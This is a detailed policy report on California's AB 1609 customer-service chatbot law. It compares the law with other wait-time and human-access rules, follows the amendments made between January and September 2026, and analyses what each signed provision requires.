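Health plans and pharmacies have their own limits. California's rules on timely access to care require health plans to let members speak to a knowledgeable customer service representative within ten minutes during normal business hours. Like AB 1609's limit, this one applies to each call, but it is shorter and has no allowance for good faith.

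The pharmacy rule, section 1707.2 of Title 16 of the state's regulations, mainly covers a pharmacist's duty to advise patients. When a pharmacy mails or delivers a prescription, a pharmacist must be available by phone to answer questions within an average of ten minutes, or the pharmacy must schedule a return call within one business hour. According to the signed text in GovBuddy, AB 1609 lets a pharmacy subject to section 1707.2 meet the law's time limit by calling back within one business hour.

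Washington State's rule for phone companies, the Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 480-120-133* (2002), limits the average wait in a month to 60 seconds, counted from when the caller chooses to speak to a representative. An average is easier to meet than a limit on each call. If nine callers each get through in 20 seconds and the tenth waits seven minutes, the average is exactly 60 seconds and the company complies. Unlike California's phone order, the rule also requires the recorded message to explain clearly how to reach a live representative, so a company can't meet the standard by hiding the option.

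The closest model for AB 1609's access rule is California's requirement that food delivery platforms have a clear and conspicuous feature for contacting a natural person. If a platform uses an automated system, a customer with a concern must be able to "promptly connect" with that person, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The requirement applies to chatbots that customers encounter before joining a queue, which the phone and water standards largely do not cover. It leaves "promptly" undefined, while AB 1609 sets a specific time limit.

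The 15-minute limit in AB 1609 is long by California's standards. Phone and water companies have to answer most callers within a minute, and health plans have ten minutes. The bill would set a limit for retailers, airlines and streaming services, which had none before.

### Attempts in Washington and Illinois

The federal government tried to set a general rule before California did. In August 2024, President Joe Biden announced a campaign against practices that waste consumers' time, including customer service "doom loops". Biden said people should be able to talk to a real person "instead of being sent through a maze of menu options and automated recordings." As part of the campaign, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau planned a rule that would let customers of banks and other financial companies reach a human by pressing one button. The bureau had not written the rule when Biden left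 office in January 2025.

In 2025, Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act. Customer service agents would have to immediately disclose their location or that they are AI, and transfer customers to a call center in the United States on request. Like AB 1609, the bill combines disclosure with a transfer on request, but it addresses jobs moving abroad at least as much as chatbots. The Senate bill would require an American company to disclose that its human agents work in Manila, while AB 1609 would not, because it allows human agents to be anywhere.

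Neither effort had produced a law by the summer of 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), written for a June 30 hearing, quotes an earlier committee's statement that federal efforts had been unsuccessful "thus far". The U.S. Senate bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

In Illinois, Representative Kevin John Olickal introduced a much simpler bill in February 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB3653* (2025) contains a single sentence of law, which would require a business that uses an automated phone system, or a text interface that simulates conversation, to offer customers a human representative at the start of the call or chat during its normal hours. The bill has no revenue threshold, so it would cover a family plumbing business with an automated phone system as well as a national bank.

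It also has no time limit. The customer with the $90 charge would see the option immediately, without guessing which words the chatbot recognizes, but might then wait an hour in the queue. AB 1609 does more about the wait and somewhat less about the start of the conversation, since a company only has to respond to commonly understood requests and doesn't have to open with the offer.

### Spain and the European Union

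Spain passed the foreign law most similar to AB 1609, Law 10/2025 of December 26, 2025, nine months before California passed its bill. The Spanish law covers companies with at least 250 employees or more than €50 million in annual turnover, as well as providers of basic services, such as energy, water, transport and telecommunications, whatever their size. Its turnover threshold is roughly a tenth of AB 1609's, so many of the companies it covers would be far too small for the Californian law to apply to them.

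Spain's law lets callers ask for a person and bars companies from relying on automated systems as their only form of customer service. Its target, a percentage like those in the CPUC's orders, is to answer 95 percent of calls within three minutes. That allows one slow answer in 20, while California's phone and water rules allow one in five. The law gave companies 12 months to adapt, so the deadline falls in the last days of December 2026, just before AB 1609 takes effect.

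The European Union's rule, Directive 2023/2673, is narrower. It deals with financial services sold at a distance, such as a loan or an insurance policy bought online. If the seller uses an online tool like a chatbot or an automated adviser to explain the product, the consumer has the right to reach a human on request. The right applies before the contract is made and, in justified cases, afterward. Member states had to apply the rules from June 19, 2026. Because a directive works through national laws, consumers rely on their own country's version.

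The directive sets no waiting time and, unlike AB 1609, is meant to make sure that people understand what they are signing. An EU customer who wants to dispute a $90 charge months later would have the right only if the case counted as "justified", and would not have it if the charge came from a streaming service.

### The rules side by side

The table leaves out bills that failed, and the federal proposals.

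| Rule | Trigger | Time limit | Coverage | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1001 (California) | Bot used online with intent to deceive, to promote a sale or sway a vote | None; disclosure only | Any person or company | None of its own |
| SB 243 (California) | Reasonable person would be misled | None; disclosure only | Companion chatbots | Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
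| Maine's chatbot law | Reasonable consumer couldn't tell | None; disclosure only | Businesses using AI chatbots with consumers | Remedies under the unfair trade practices law |
| Utah's AI law | Consumer asks, or interaction is high-risk | None; disclosure only | Businesses using generative AI with consumers | Civil penalty per violation |
| General Order 133-D, through 2026 | Call to customer service, after any menus | 80% within 60 seconds | Landline companies, with some exceptions | Fines after three months of failure |
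| General Order 133-E, from 2027 | Call to customer service | 80% within 60 seconds | Landline and fixed internet phone providers with 5,000 or more lines | Fines with no three-month grace period |
| General Order 103-A | Caller asks for a representative | 80% within 30 seconds | Larger water utilities with automated call systems | Corrective plan if below 60% |
| Pharmacy rule, section 1707.2 | Patient calls about a mailed or delivered prescription | Ten minutes on average, or a return call within one business hour | Pharmacies | Discipline by the Board of Pharmacy |
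| Health plan rule (California) | Member calls the plan | Ten minutes | State-regulated health plans | Action by the state regulator, including fines |
| HB 3653 (Illinois), as introduced | Start of an automated call or chat | None | Any business with automated customer support | Through the state's consumer fraud law |
| Law 10/2025 (Spain) | Customer calls | 95% within three minutes | 250 employees, €50 million turnover, or basic services | Fines under consumer law |
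| Directive 2023/2673 (EU) | Consumer using an online tool asks for a human | None | Financial services sold at a distance | Set by each member state |
| AB 1609 (California) | Customer asks for a person; separately, chatbot likely to mislead | Good faith effort: 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Businesses with more than $500 million in revenue | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 per violation |

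## How the bill changed between January and September 2026

Rick Chavez Zbur, a Democrat from Hollywood, traces AB 1609 to a call he made during the COVID-19 pandemic to get medication for his mother. He drove to the pharmacy with the call still connected and showed the staff that he had been on hold for four hours, according to ABC 10's *California Bill Proposes a 5-Minute Limit on Customer Service Hold Times*. GovTech's *California Lawmakers Consider 15-Minute Mandate for Reaching a Live Agent*, which reprints an interview by the news site SFGATE, describes another time when a credit card company's chatbot didn't understand what he wanted, though he eventually reached a person.

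The pharmacy in the story didn't answer its phone, and no chatbot was involved. That may be why so much of the bill is about waiting, even though its official title is "Customer service chatbots."

### The union behind the bill

The bill was sponsored by District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union with many members who answer customer calls for a living. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps write it. When Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced the bill on January 20, the union's vice president, Frank Arce, said that human support was more effective and better for privacy, according to Zbur's office in *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act*. TechEquity, an advocacy group that campaigns on the effects of the tech industry, also spoke in support of the bill that day.

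By August the bill had 13 registered supporters: ten labor organizations, TechEquity, a group of state retirees and the Santa Monica Democratic Club. None was a general consumer organization, though Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur called the bill "a basic consumer protection" in his office's *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly*.

Supporters argued that automation leaves customers unable to get help and displaces customer service workers. TechEquity gave the example of someone whose health suffers because they can't reach a pharmacist. The surveys that lawmakers cited support the first claim, at least as a matter of opinion. The claim about jobs is harder to check, and staff of the Assembly Appropriations Committee wrote that they could not verify how many of these jobs Californians hold. No version of the bill required companies to employ a certain number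 of agents or keep them in the state.

The bill's opponents gave the job argument some of its best support. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), an April 9 letter on behalf of eleven business groups, warned that companies might have to lay off other staff to pay for call center workers. If that is right, the bill would have protected jobs like those of the union's members, but some other workers might have lost theirs. The letter did not estimate how many jobs would be protected or lost.

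### January and March: five minutes and a required phone line

The January text only stated that the legislature intended to require large businesses to offer human customer service from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day and connect customers to a person within five minutes of a request. It excluded small businesses but didn't define "large." It also called for "tracking mechanisms" to show whether companies complied.

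The March 19 version, the first to contain rules, set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue and covered only businesses that made a customer service chatbot available to people in California. It kept the five-minute limit and the daily hours. No single hold on a phone call could last more than five minutes, and all the holds in a call could total no more than ten. If a chatbot answered the phone, a person had to take over within five minutes of the call, even if the caller didn't ask for one. Businesses that sold online also had to offer a phone line. The tracking requirement was gone from this version and all later ones, according to the bill texts in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), a page on the news organization's Digital Democracy site.

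A pharmacy chain that left callers on hold for four hours but had no chatbot would not have broken the March rules.

The Chamber's coalition objected mainly that time limits make agents rush. Its best example was a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to transfer a retirement account. The agent has to confirm the death and the caller's identity and legal authority, and may need to put the caller on hold several times. An agent with ten minutes of hold time for the whole call would be tempted to skip a check, which could help a fraudster.

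The objection is weaker against the limit on how long it takes to reach an agent. No version of the bill limited the length of a conversation, so an agent could spend an hour with the executor. The next callers would wait longer, though, and the company would then have to hire more agents or hurry the ones it had. The coalition said limits were unnecessary because businesses don't want dissatisfied customers. But in a May 4 letter, the California Chamber of Commerce asked Zbur to remove prospective customers from the bill, arguing that they can go to a competitor, while existing customers can get support from only one source. If that is so, a company has less reason to worry about dissatisfying its existing customers.

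The April letter also argued that phone service can be less secure. Customers sometimes have to upload documents to prove who they are, and call recordings can contain a lot of sensitive information. This is a good argument against the March version's requirement that every online business open a phone line, but not against human agents, who can also answer in a secure chat.

Some of the coalition's other numbers were inflated. It warned that a company on the East Coast might need to staff its call center for 16 hours a day to cover 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. in California. The time difference is three hours, so a company that also covered those same hours in Eastern time would need 13 hours of staffing.

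The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), a comment the libertarian think tank sent to legislators on March 25, focused on changes in demand. Suppose 100 customers an hour normally ask for a person, but 300 do so just after the monthly bills go out. The March version made no allowance for good faith or appointments, so a company would have to staff for the 300 to comply. Reason pointed out that companies use chatbots largely to handle such peaks.

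Reason proposed that the legislature regulate whether companies solve customers' problems instead of how long customers wait. The research on Taobao gives this some support, since reaching a human agent there often didn't settle the matter. But it is much harder to tell whether a company has solved a problem than whether it answered in time, and Reason did not suggest a definition of "solved". Intercom counts some customers who leave without replying as "resolved", and legislators would have to decide whether to do the same. They would also have to decide how to count a customer who is correctly told that no refund is due and leaves angry.

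Its argument about evidence was stronger. Without a duty to record response times, it said, the attorney general would have to rely on consumer complaints. Reason believed that the bill at least required a process for handling them. The official summary of the March version mentions one, but the text only defines the word "complaint" and never uses it again.

### April: 15 minutes and a "good faith effort"

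Zbur rewrote most of the bill on April 14, two days before its first hearing. The limits for reaching a person and for a single hold both rose to 15 minutes, and the limit on total hold time rose from ten minutes to an hour. Businesses now only had to make a "good faith effort" to meet these limits. Zbur told SFGATE that lobbyists had at one point asked for up to an hour to connect a customer and that he had settled on 15 minutes.

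Many of the other changes matched requests in the coalition's April letter. The bill no longer covered smart speakers or services with a free option. A business could choose its own ten-hour day instead of 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., and the exemption for emergencies became a broader one for unforeseen circumstances beyond the business's control. One requirement for telling customers about a chatbot replaced four detailed ones. A business had to post a phone number only if it already had a phone line for customer service.

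Customers gained some rights as well. A business had to estimate the wait time and let the customer choose between connecting as soon as feasible and making an appointment. The customer could also choose to communicate by text, email or phone. The coalition feared that letting customers choose the phone would force every business to open a phone line after all.

Two of the April changes made the bill tougher on business. Under the March version, a company would have faced penalties only if it had engaged in "a pattern or practice" of violations. The coalition had complained that nobody could tell how many violations made a pattern, and asked whether keeping five customers on hold a few seconds too long would be enough. Zbur deleted the phrase instead of defining it, so a company could face a penalty of up to $10,000 for a single violation. In its May letter, the coalition said it had asked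 for the term to be clarified.

The other change, made on April 14, removed the condition that a business use a chatbot. The bill then covered any business with more than $500 million in revenue that provides goods and services to consumers. Some accounts date this change to June, but the bill's texts confirm the April date. The coalition wrote in May that the change had "vastly expanded" the bill and that it did not think Zbur had meant to do so, and it raised the point again in June. Zbur never restored the condition, so he evidently wanted the wider bill or was at least content with it.

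The wider April version also resolved an objection from Internet.Works, a lobby group for midsize tech companies such as Etsy and Strava. The group had argued that if offering a chatbot triggered the duty to provide human agents, companies would replace their chatbots with static help pages. The April version applied the duty whether or not a company offered a chatbot, so companies could not avoid it by dropping theirs.

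Legislators may not have noticed the change. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's staff analysis for the April 16 hearing still listed the chatbot condition. It also described an exception that is not in any version of the bill, for cases in which time pressure on employees might lead to fraud. The exception's wording resembles a passage in the coalition's April letter, so it may come from a proposal that Zbur turned down. The staff summary for the full Assembly's vote repeated both mistakes, and members who relied on it would have thought the bill narrower than it was.

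The privacy committee approved the bill 9 to 4, and its staff wrote that the good faith standard significantly reduced the burden on companies. The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved it 9 to 3 on April 21, but its staff thought the same standard was vague and suggested that Zbur define it. The Appropriations Committee approved the bill 11 to 4 on May 14.

On May 27 the Assembly passed the bill 56 to 16. Democrats cast all the votes in favor and Republicans all the votes against. Eight members did not vote, including Lori Wilson, whose own bill on undisclosed bots had failed the year before.

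### June: penalties, exemptions and appointments

The June 10 version gave the coalition much of what it had asked for in May, though usually with a change it disliked. The coalition wanted penalties capped at $2,500 for a first violation, after a warning and a chance to fix the problem, and at $5,000 for later ones. Zbur set the caps at $5,000 and $10,000, without the warning. The coalition also wanted the law to treat a company as acting in good faith if it used "commercially reasonable and practicable" methods. Zbur agreed but required the methods to also be "designed and intended to achieve compliance", which the coalition thought would lead to arguments about a company's intentions.

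The same version removed the attorney general's power to adopt regulations, another change the coalition had asked for. The coalition had also complained that nobody knew how the state would measure good faith. Regulations can clarify that kind of question, but the coalition preferred to settle such points in the bill itself.

Zbur consistently refused the coalition's request that the right to a person apply only after a chatbot had failed to deal with the problem. That condition would have let a company decide when its chatbot had failed, and the customer disputing the $90 charge might have had to argue with the chatbot about whether it had answered the question. In every version from April on, the customer only had to ask for a person.

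The rules on appointments changed twice in June. In April, the bill let the customer choose between an appointment and waiting. The June 10 version let the business decide whether to offer an appointment. If it did, it generally had to schedule the appointment within an hour of the request or, if it was too late that day, within an hour of opening the next business day. The customer could still ask for a different day.

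On June 15, the California Chamber of Commerce wrote on behalf of a group that now numbered 20 organizations. The Chamber asked for a longer deadline, mentioning 48 hours, and for confirmation that an appointment would count as compliance. Without these changes, it said, companies might have to staff for their busiest periods at all times, a complaint Reason also made.

Zbur largely agreed. The June 25 version lets a business choose between connecting the customer within 15 minutes and giving a specific appointment within one business day. If a customer makes a request on a Friday afternoon, a business that closes for the weekend can schedule the appointment for Monday, which can be more than 48 hours later. Customers lost the wait estimate and the right to ask for another day.

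This handles fluctuating demand well. In the earlier example, the company could connect 100 customers at once and give appointments to the other 200. It is also the largest concession Zbur made, because a company that doesn't want to connect anyone within 15 minutes can give everyone an appointment.

When SFGATE raised Internet.Works' complaint that agents would put speed first, Zbur said he was firm on 15 minutes because someone who calls during a lunch hour should be able to get the matter done before going back to work. By then the bill was on its way to the Senate Appropriations Committee, and the June 25 version already let the company call that person the next day. Zbur's argument works against a one-hour wait, which would use up the whole lunch break, but it doesn't support the bill as it stood unless the company schedules the call for the next day's lunch break.

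Internet.Works' statement in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for June 30 was also out of date. It said the bill would require phone support and treat a free app like a paid subscription. The April version had already dropped the phone requirement for online businesses and excluded services with a free option, and the June 10 version explicitly said that a business without phone service didn't have to start one. The analysis had a similar error in its opening summary, which gave companies one hour for an appointment, while its description of the bill correctly gave them one business day.

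Opponents had a better case when they said that one rule cannot fit all industries. The California Manufacturers & Technology Association pointed out that its members get technical questions that may need an engineer, often in bursts after a product launch or a supply problem. The coalition added that utilities have to put emergencies ahead of routine questions. A standard of what is commercially reasonable leaves room for such differences, since what is practicable for a streaming service may not be for a maker of industrial pumps, although the same time limits apply to both.

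Zbur dealt with the rest through exemptions. The April version exempted phone services that comply with the state utility commission's own rules. The June 10 version added nonprofit hospitals and lines used only for business, and the June 25 version added for-profit hospitals and credit bureaus. Phone companies at least have their own waiting-time standards. The hospital exemption is harder to reconcile with the case for the bill, because it covers billing, insurance and appointments, and Zbur had named health care as a field where failing to reach a person can have serious consequences. No hospital association appears among the registered opponents, so it is unclear from the record who asked for the exemption.

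The Senate privacy committee approved the bill 7 to 0 on June 22, with its two Republican members not voting. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 11 to 1 on June 30.

### August: the last amendments

The Senate Appropriations Committee, which had stopped Wilson's bill in 2025, warned of court costs for AB 1609 too. It added that the state Department of Justice would need at least a few hundred thousand dollars a year if the attorney general decided to enforce the law. On August 3 the committee put the bill on its suspense file, where it holds expensive bills until it decides on them together. Ten days later it approved the bill 5 to 2, with amendments from Zbur.

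Several of the August 13 amendments again followed the coalition's requests. The bill now named power shutoffs and computer or telecom outages as valid excuses, and its exemption for business lines now covered communication with government agencies and nonprofits. Zbur also exempted water service that complies with the utility commission's standards and clarified that the 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

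The June version required a "clear and conspicuous" way for customers to ask for a person, and staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee had expected a button on each online chatbot. The August version requires only a "simple" feature and allows commonly understood spoken or typed requests, so a company doesn't need to display a button.

The June version said that a business without phone service on January 1, 2026, did not have to start offering it. In the August version, Zbur moved the date to January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect. A company that had a phone line when Zbur introduced the bill can close it before that date and still use this exemption, as long as customers can promptly reach an agent in some other way.

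One amendment helped customers, by changing the test for disclosing a chatbot from "would be" misled to "is likely to be" misled.

The final amendments, made on August 20, changed the definition of a company's regular business hours so that they depend only on when it provides customer service, and no longer on when its managers and office staff are at work. They also let pharmacies call back within one business hour instead of answering within 15 minutes. In Zbur's case, a callback within an hour would still have saved him about three hours and the drive.

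| Version | Time to reach a person | Longest hold, single and total | Appointments | Businesses covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 20 (intent only) | 5 minutes | 5 minutes; no total | None | "Large" businesses, undefined | None stated |
| March 19 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes; 10 minutes | None | Over $500 million in revenue, with a chatbot | $10,000 per violation, for a pattern or practice |
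| April 14 | 15 minutes, good faith effort | 15 minutes; 1 hour | Customer may choose one | Over $500 million, with or without a chatbot; regulated phone service exempt | $10,000 per violation |
| June 10 | Same | Same | Business may offer one, generally within an hour | Nonprofit hospitals and business lines also exempt | $5,000, then $10,000 |
| June 25 | Same, or an appointment | Same, counted after an agent connects | Business may give one within one business day | All hospitals and credit bureaus also exempt | Same |
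| August 13 | Same; email, web forms and voicemail excluded | Same | Same | Regulated water service also exempt | Same |
| August 20 (final) | Same; pharmacies may call back within one business hour | Same | Same | Same | Same |

### The final votes and the signature

The concessions did not win over the business groups. The Chamber's letters had 11 signatories in April, 16 in May and 20 in June, and by late August about two dozen organizations had registered opposition. The bankers and credit unions had said in April that they would oppose the bill unless Zbur amended it, but they still opposed it after he amended it repeatedly. Zbur told SFGATE that people who represent large companies had called it "a great bill", but he did not name them.

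Trade associations may have kept opposing the bill partly because it covered more companies after April, even though it required less of each. They also have little reason to withdraw their opposition while they are still getting amendments.

The Senate passed the bill 29 to 9 on August 30, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 58 to 18 the next day. Each side had two more votes than in the Assembly's May vote, so the summer's amendments had hardly changed the balance there.

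Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 28, and it became Chapter 733 of the Statutes of 2026. The bill's official history does not include a reason for his approval.

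## What the signed law requires, provision by provision

The Act adds five sections, 22625 to 22629, to California's Business and Professions Code. The chaptered text, which GovBuddy reproduces in full, is under 2,000 words long and leaves some terms, such as "business day", undefined. No court has interpreted the Act yet, so where the wording is ambiguous, companies will have to choose a reading before January 1.

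### Which companies and customers the Act covers

The Act defines a "large private business" as one that provides goods and services to customers and has gross annual revenue of more than $500 million nationally. "Nationally" presumably means in the United States, so a Japanese retailer with $10 billion in worldwide sales but only $300 million in America would be too small. A company's size in California doesn't matter, so one with $600 million in national revenue and a few hundred Californian customers owes them the same service as a company with millions of customers in the state. "Private" seems to distinguish companies from government agencies, such as the Department of Motor Vehicles, so publicly traded companies would also count.

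The definition doesn't specify which year's revenue counts, whether a parent company must include its subsidiaries' revenue, or how franchises are treated. A hotel chain might be well above the threshold while the separate owner of each hotel is far below it, and a guest with a billing problem may not know which of them is responsible.

The Act probably covers companies that provide only services, such as many banks and streaming services, even though "goods and services" read literally would cover only companies that provide both. The Act exempts credit bureaus, which are service businesses, and that exemption would have little purpose if service businesses weren't covered.

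The law covers large businesses whether or not they have a chatbot. Faisal (2026), in *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*, writes that it applies to large businesses that also "make a customer service chatbot available" in California, but Zbur deleted that condition in April. The deletion matters most to people who use traditional phone lines. A furniture chain that has never used AI and leaves callers on hold for an hour has the same duty to connect them to a person as a company with a chatbot.

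A customer is a natural person residing in California, as determined by the address on their account. Someone from San Diego keeps their rights under the Act when calling from a hotel in Chicago. The Act doesn't cover a New Yorker on holiday in San Diego, or a Berkeley student whose account still lists a parent's address in Nevada. The rule is easy to apply once the company knows who is asking, but when an anonymous visitor opens a chat, the company has to ask for a login first or offer everyone a human representative.

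The Act's definitions of an agent and a chatbot both mention service to "prospective and existing customers", but a person who has never bought anything from a company usually has no account there, and so no account address. Someone without an account probably can't claim the right to reach a person. Zbur kept the phrase after the Chamber of Commerce asked him to remove prospective customers, so he presumably wanted it to have some effect. It would matter for a bank customer who asks about a mortgage, because that person is a prospective borrower whose address is already on file. People without accounts do get some protection from chatbots that pass for people, because that part of the Act refers to any "reasonable person" who interacts with the chatbot and doesn't mention accounts.

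The right to ask for a person applies during the company's regular business hours, when it customarily provides customer service. Those hours exclude state and federal holidays and days when the company is ordinarily closed. On Thanksgiving, for example, an airline passenger has no right to an agent under the Act, even if the airline has agents working. Because January 1, 2027, is also a holiday, customers can first use the right on Saturday, January 2, at companies with weekend service, and on Monday, January 4, at the rest.

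The definition adds that regular business hours "includes" ten hours a day over a five-day week, or eight hours a day over a seven-day week. California Assembly staff treated ten hours as the length of the business day in their analysis of the April version. The signed text doesn't specify whether these schedules are a minimum or examples. A company that answers its phones for four hours a day has to extend its hours if they are a minimum, but not if they are examples, because four hours is what it customarily provides.

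A customer could instead argue that a chatbot running all night is itself a "customer-service function", so the company's regular hours never end. This reading is unlikely because the two schedules would be pointless if every company with a chatbot needed human agents around the clock.

The Act doesn't specify a time zone either. A company in New York whose agents work from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. Eastern time stops taking calls at 3 p.m. Pacific time. Customers in Los Angeles who finish work at five would have to call before work or during a break.

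### When a chatbot has to identify itself

A large private business may not represent that a customer service chatbot is a human. This ban applies at all times, and a good faith effort is not enough to satisfy it. It also applies regardless of what the company intended. If a chatbot generates a story about its childhood, the company can't easily defend itself by pointing out that nobody instructed the chatbot to do that.

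A separate rule covers chatbots that don't claim to be either human or artificial. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled into believing that such a chatbot is human, the company must disclose clearly and conspicuously that it is artificial. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026), a news report based on the governor's announcement, incorrectly describes disclosure as required in every case. Under the signed text, a chatbot called "Anna" with a photograph and a fluent manner almost certainly needs a notice, while one called "Order Bot" with a robot icon and stiff replies may not. Most companies will probably put a notice on every chatbot anyway, since adding one costs less than a dispute over what a reasonable person would think.

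Section 22626 uses the phrase "is likely to be misled". The official summary printed with the law still has the older test, under which the person "would be" misled, but the summary is not part of the law.

The disclosure must be in the medium the chatbot uses to interact with the customer. A phone call therefore requires a spoken notice, and a sentence in the website's terms of use isn't enough. The Act doesn't specify when the notice must appear or how often, which could matter after a handoff. If a chatbot identifies itself at the start of a chat, a human agent takes over, and the chatbot then returns to ask whether there is anything else, the customer may well think the agent is still there, so the company would be wise to repeat the notice.

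### How a customer asks for a person

During its regular business hours, a company must give customers a "simple customer service feature" for requesting an agent on every platform where it provides customer service. That includes its phone line and website chat, and presumably text messages and social media if it helps customers there.

The company meets this duty if customers can make the request through "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests". A customer might press zero, tap "Talk to a person", type "agent" or say "representative". The word "or" suggests that a company needs only one of these methods on each platform, so a phone menu with an option for an agent wouldn't also have to recognize speech.

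A chatbot that responds only to "escalate" would clearly fail, because few customers would think of that word and so it isn't a commonly understood command. A phone menu that hides the option to reach a person behind four layers of billing questions would also clearly fail, because it isn't simple. A phone system that recognizes "representative" but not "can I talk to somebody" is harder to judge. The company could argue that it accepts the usual word, and the customer could reply that everyone understands the other phrase too.

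Customers can ask for a person in their first message or after the chatbot has correctly refused their request. If an airline passenger is refused compensation and demands a supervisor, the airline must let them speak to a person, but it doesn't have to pay the compensation. The only condition for reaching a person is that the customer needs assistance with goods or services that the company offers or provides.

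The Act doesn't forbid a chatbot from answering a request for a person with a question such as "What is this about?", and the reply may help the company find the right agent. But the time limit starts when the customer asks for a person, not when they enter the queue. If a chatbot spends six minutes collecting an order number, a photograph and a description of the problem, the company has nine minutes left.

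### Fifteen minutes or an appointment

When a customer asks for an agent, the company must make a good faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. At the appointed time, an agent must call or otherwise connect with the customer. The company chooses which option to offer. It can offer an appointment without showing that its agents were busy, and the customer has no right to wait in the queue instead.

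News reports often leave out part of this rule. *Customer Service Wait Times* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Act requires large companies to connect customers to live agents within 15 minutes, but its description omits the option of an appointment. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), businesses have 15 minutes to connect the customer or book a callback. The Act sets a deadline for when the appointment takes place, but not for booking it. A company that leaves a customer in the queue for 40 minutes and then offers a call the next morning has arguably complied, though a prosecutor might question its good faith.

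The agent has to be a natural person who serves customers for the company as an employee, contractor or representative. The Act doesn't require the agent to know much about the product or have the authority to approve a refund. A company could therefore meet the limit with a receptionist who takes down the details and passes the customer to a specialist. The wait for the specialist would count as hold time, which the Act limits separately.

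The Act doesn't require agents to write their own replies. On Taobao, agents could send an AI's suggested reply with one click, and a Californian who reached such an agent would have reached a person under the Act. But if a worker only watched over dozens of chats that an AI conducted, the customers would probably still be talking to a chatbot, because the worker wouldn't be providing "direct" service to them.

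The company also doesn't have to connect customers through the channel they used. It can answer a chat request by phoning the customer, which is inconvenient for someone in a meeting and useless to someone who can't hear. The April version gave customers a choice of channel, but the signed version does not.

An appointment has to be at a "specific" time, such as "Monday at 11:40" rather than "We'll call you when an agent is free." Many companies let callers hang up and keep their place in the queue until an agent calls back. That callback counts as a connection if it comes within 15 minutes. If it comes after 25 minutes and the company never named a time, it is neither a timely connection nor an appointment. It is less clear whether a two-hour window, like those given for deliveries, is specific enough.

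The Act doesn't specify what happens if the agent fails to call. But it describes the appointment as a time at which an agent "will call or connect", so a company that schedules calls without the staff to make them would struggle to show good faith. If the agent calls on time and the customer doesn't answer, the company has probably met its obligation.

No agency is clearly responsible for filling these gaps. The signed text does not give the attorney general power to write regulations. Zbur removed that power in June, though GovBuddy's summary of the Act mentions it. Companies will have to work out for themselves what counts as a "business day". If a company has agents on duty every day, Saturday may count as one, which would shorten its deadline for requests made on a Friday.

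A business subject to section 1707.2, the pharmacy rule, has a third option of returning the customer's call within one business hour. The Senate's August 24 floor analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, describes that section as "governing pharmacists". Faisal wrongly presents the one-hour call as an option for any covered business. An airline that promises to call back within the next hour, and does so after 50 minutes, has used neither of the two options open to it. It could comply by promising a call at a specific time, which would be an appointment.

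The pharmacy option adds little, because every company can already schedule a call for the next business day. The only difference is that a pharmacy doesn't have to name the exact minute. But the option may also help some companies that sell much more than medicine, because its wording refers to a "business" subject to the pharmacy rule, not to calls about prescriptions. A supermarket chain with pharmacies in its stores could try to use it for a customer whose groceries never arrived. The exception's purpose suggests a narrower reading, limited to calls to the pharmacy.

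### Holds, transfers and phone numbers

Once an agent has connected, the company must make a good faith effort not to keep the customer on hold or waiting for more than 15 minutes at any time. Holds, waits and "escalation queues" (lines for a supervisor or specialist) should total no more than an hour.

The official summary describes these as limits on "telephonic" hold times, but the provision also covers a customer who is "made to wait". That wording fits a chat in which the agent stops replying for 20 minutes to help other customers. Such waits can be common where agents handle several chats at once, as on Taobao, even when nobody has put the customer on hold.

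The law is less clear about which minutes count toward the hour. The 15-minute limit on each hold expressly applies "after connection" with an agent, but the one-hour limit on the total doesn't repeat those words. Since both limits are in the same sentence and escalation queues come after a first agent, the hour most likely starts at connection too. On that reading, a customer could wait 15 minutes for an agent and then spend an hour on hold, 75 minutes in all, without the company exceeding any limit.

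The Act doesn't address dropped calls. If the line fails after 50 minutes of holds and the customer calls back, the company could treat the second call as a new request with a new hour, though the customer would reasonably see it as the same problem. The Act also doesn't require the agent to resolve the problem before the conversation ends.

Companies that sell to Californians online and have a customer service phone line must post the number clearly and conspicuously on their website. The Act doesn't require the number to be on the home page or in the company's app, and the line may open with an automated menu as long as callers can ask for a person. Unlike the time limits, this duty has no good faith standard, and it is the easiest of the Act's duties for an outsider to check.

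### What is outside the Act

Some exclusions remove only the duties about reaching a person. Others exempt a service or business from the entire Act, including the ban on posing as human.

The 15-minute limit on waiting doesn't apply to email, web contact forms or voicemail, so an agent who takes two hours to answer an email doesn't break it. The exclusion mentions only the 15 minutes, so it is unclear whether a customer who asks for a person by email must still get an appointment within one business day. An email chatbot that signs its replies "Anna" must still not pass for a person.

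The exclusion also applies when the "connection", and not just the request, is by email or web form. A company might therefore argue that it can answer a chat request by email and take as long as it likes. A court is unlikely to accept this argument, because it would let companies avoid the main duty whenever they wanted.

The law doesn't require a company to offer customer service through a channel that it hasn't made available to customers as of January 1, 2027. A company without phone support on that date doesn't have to add it, as long as customers can promptly connect with an agent another way. A company that offers only an email address probably can't meet that condition.

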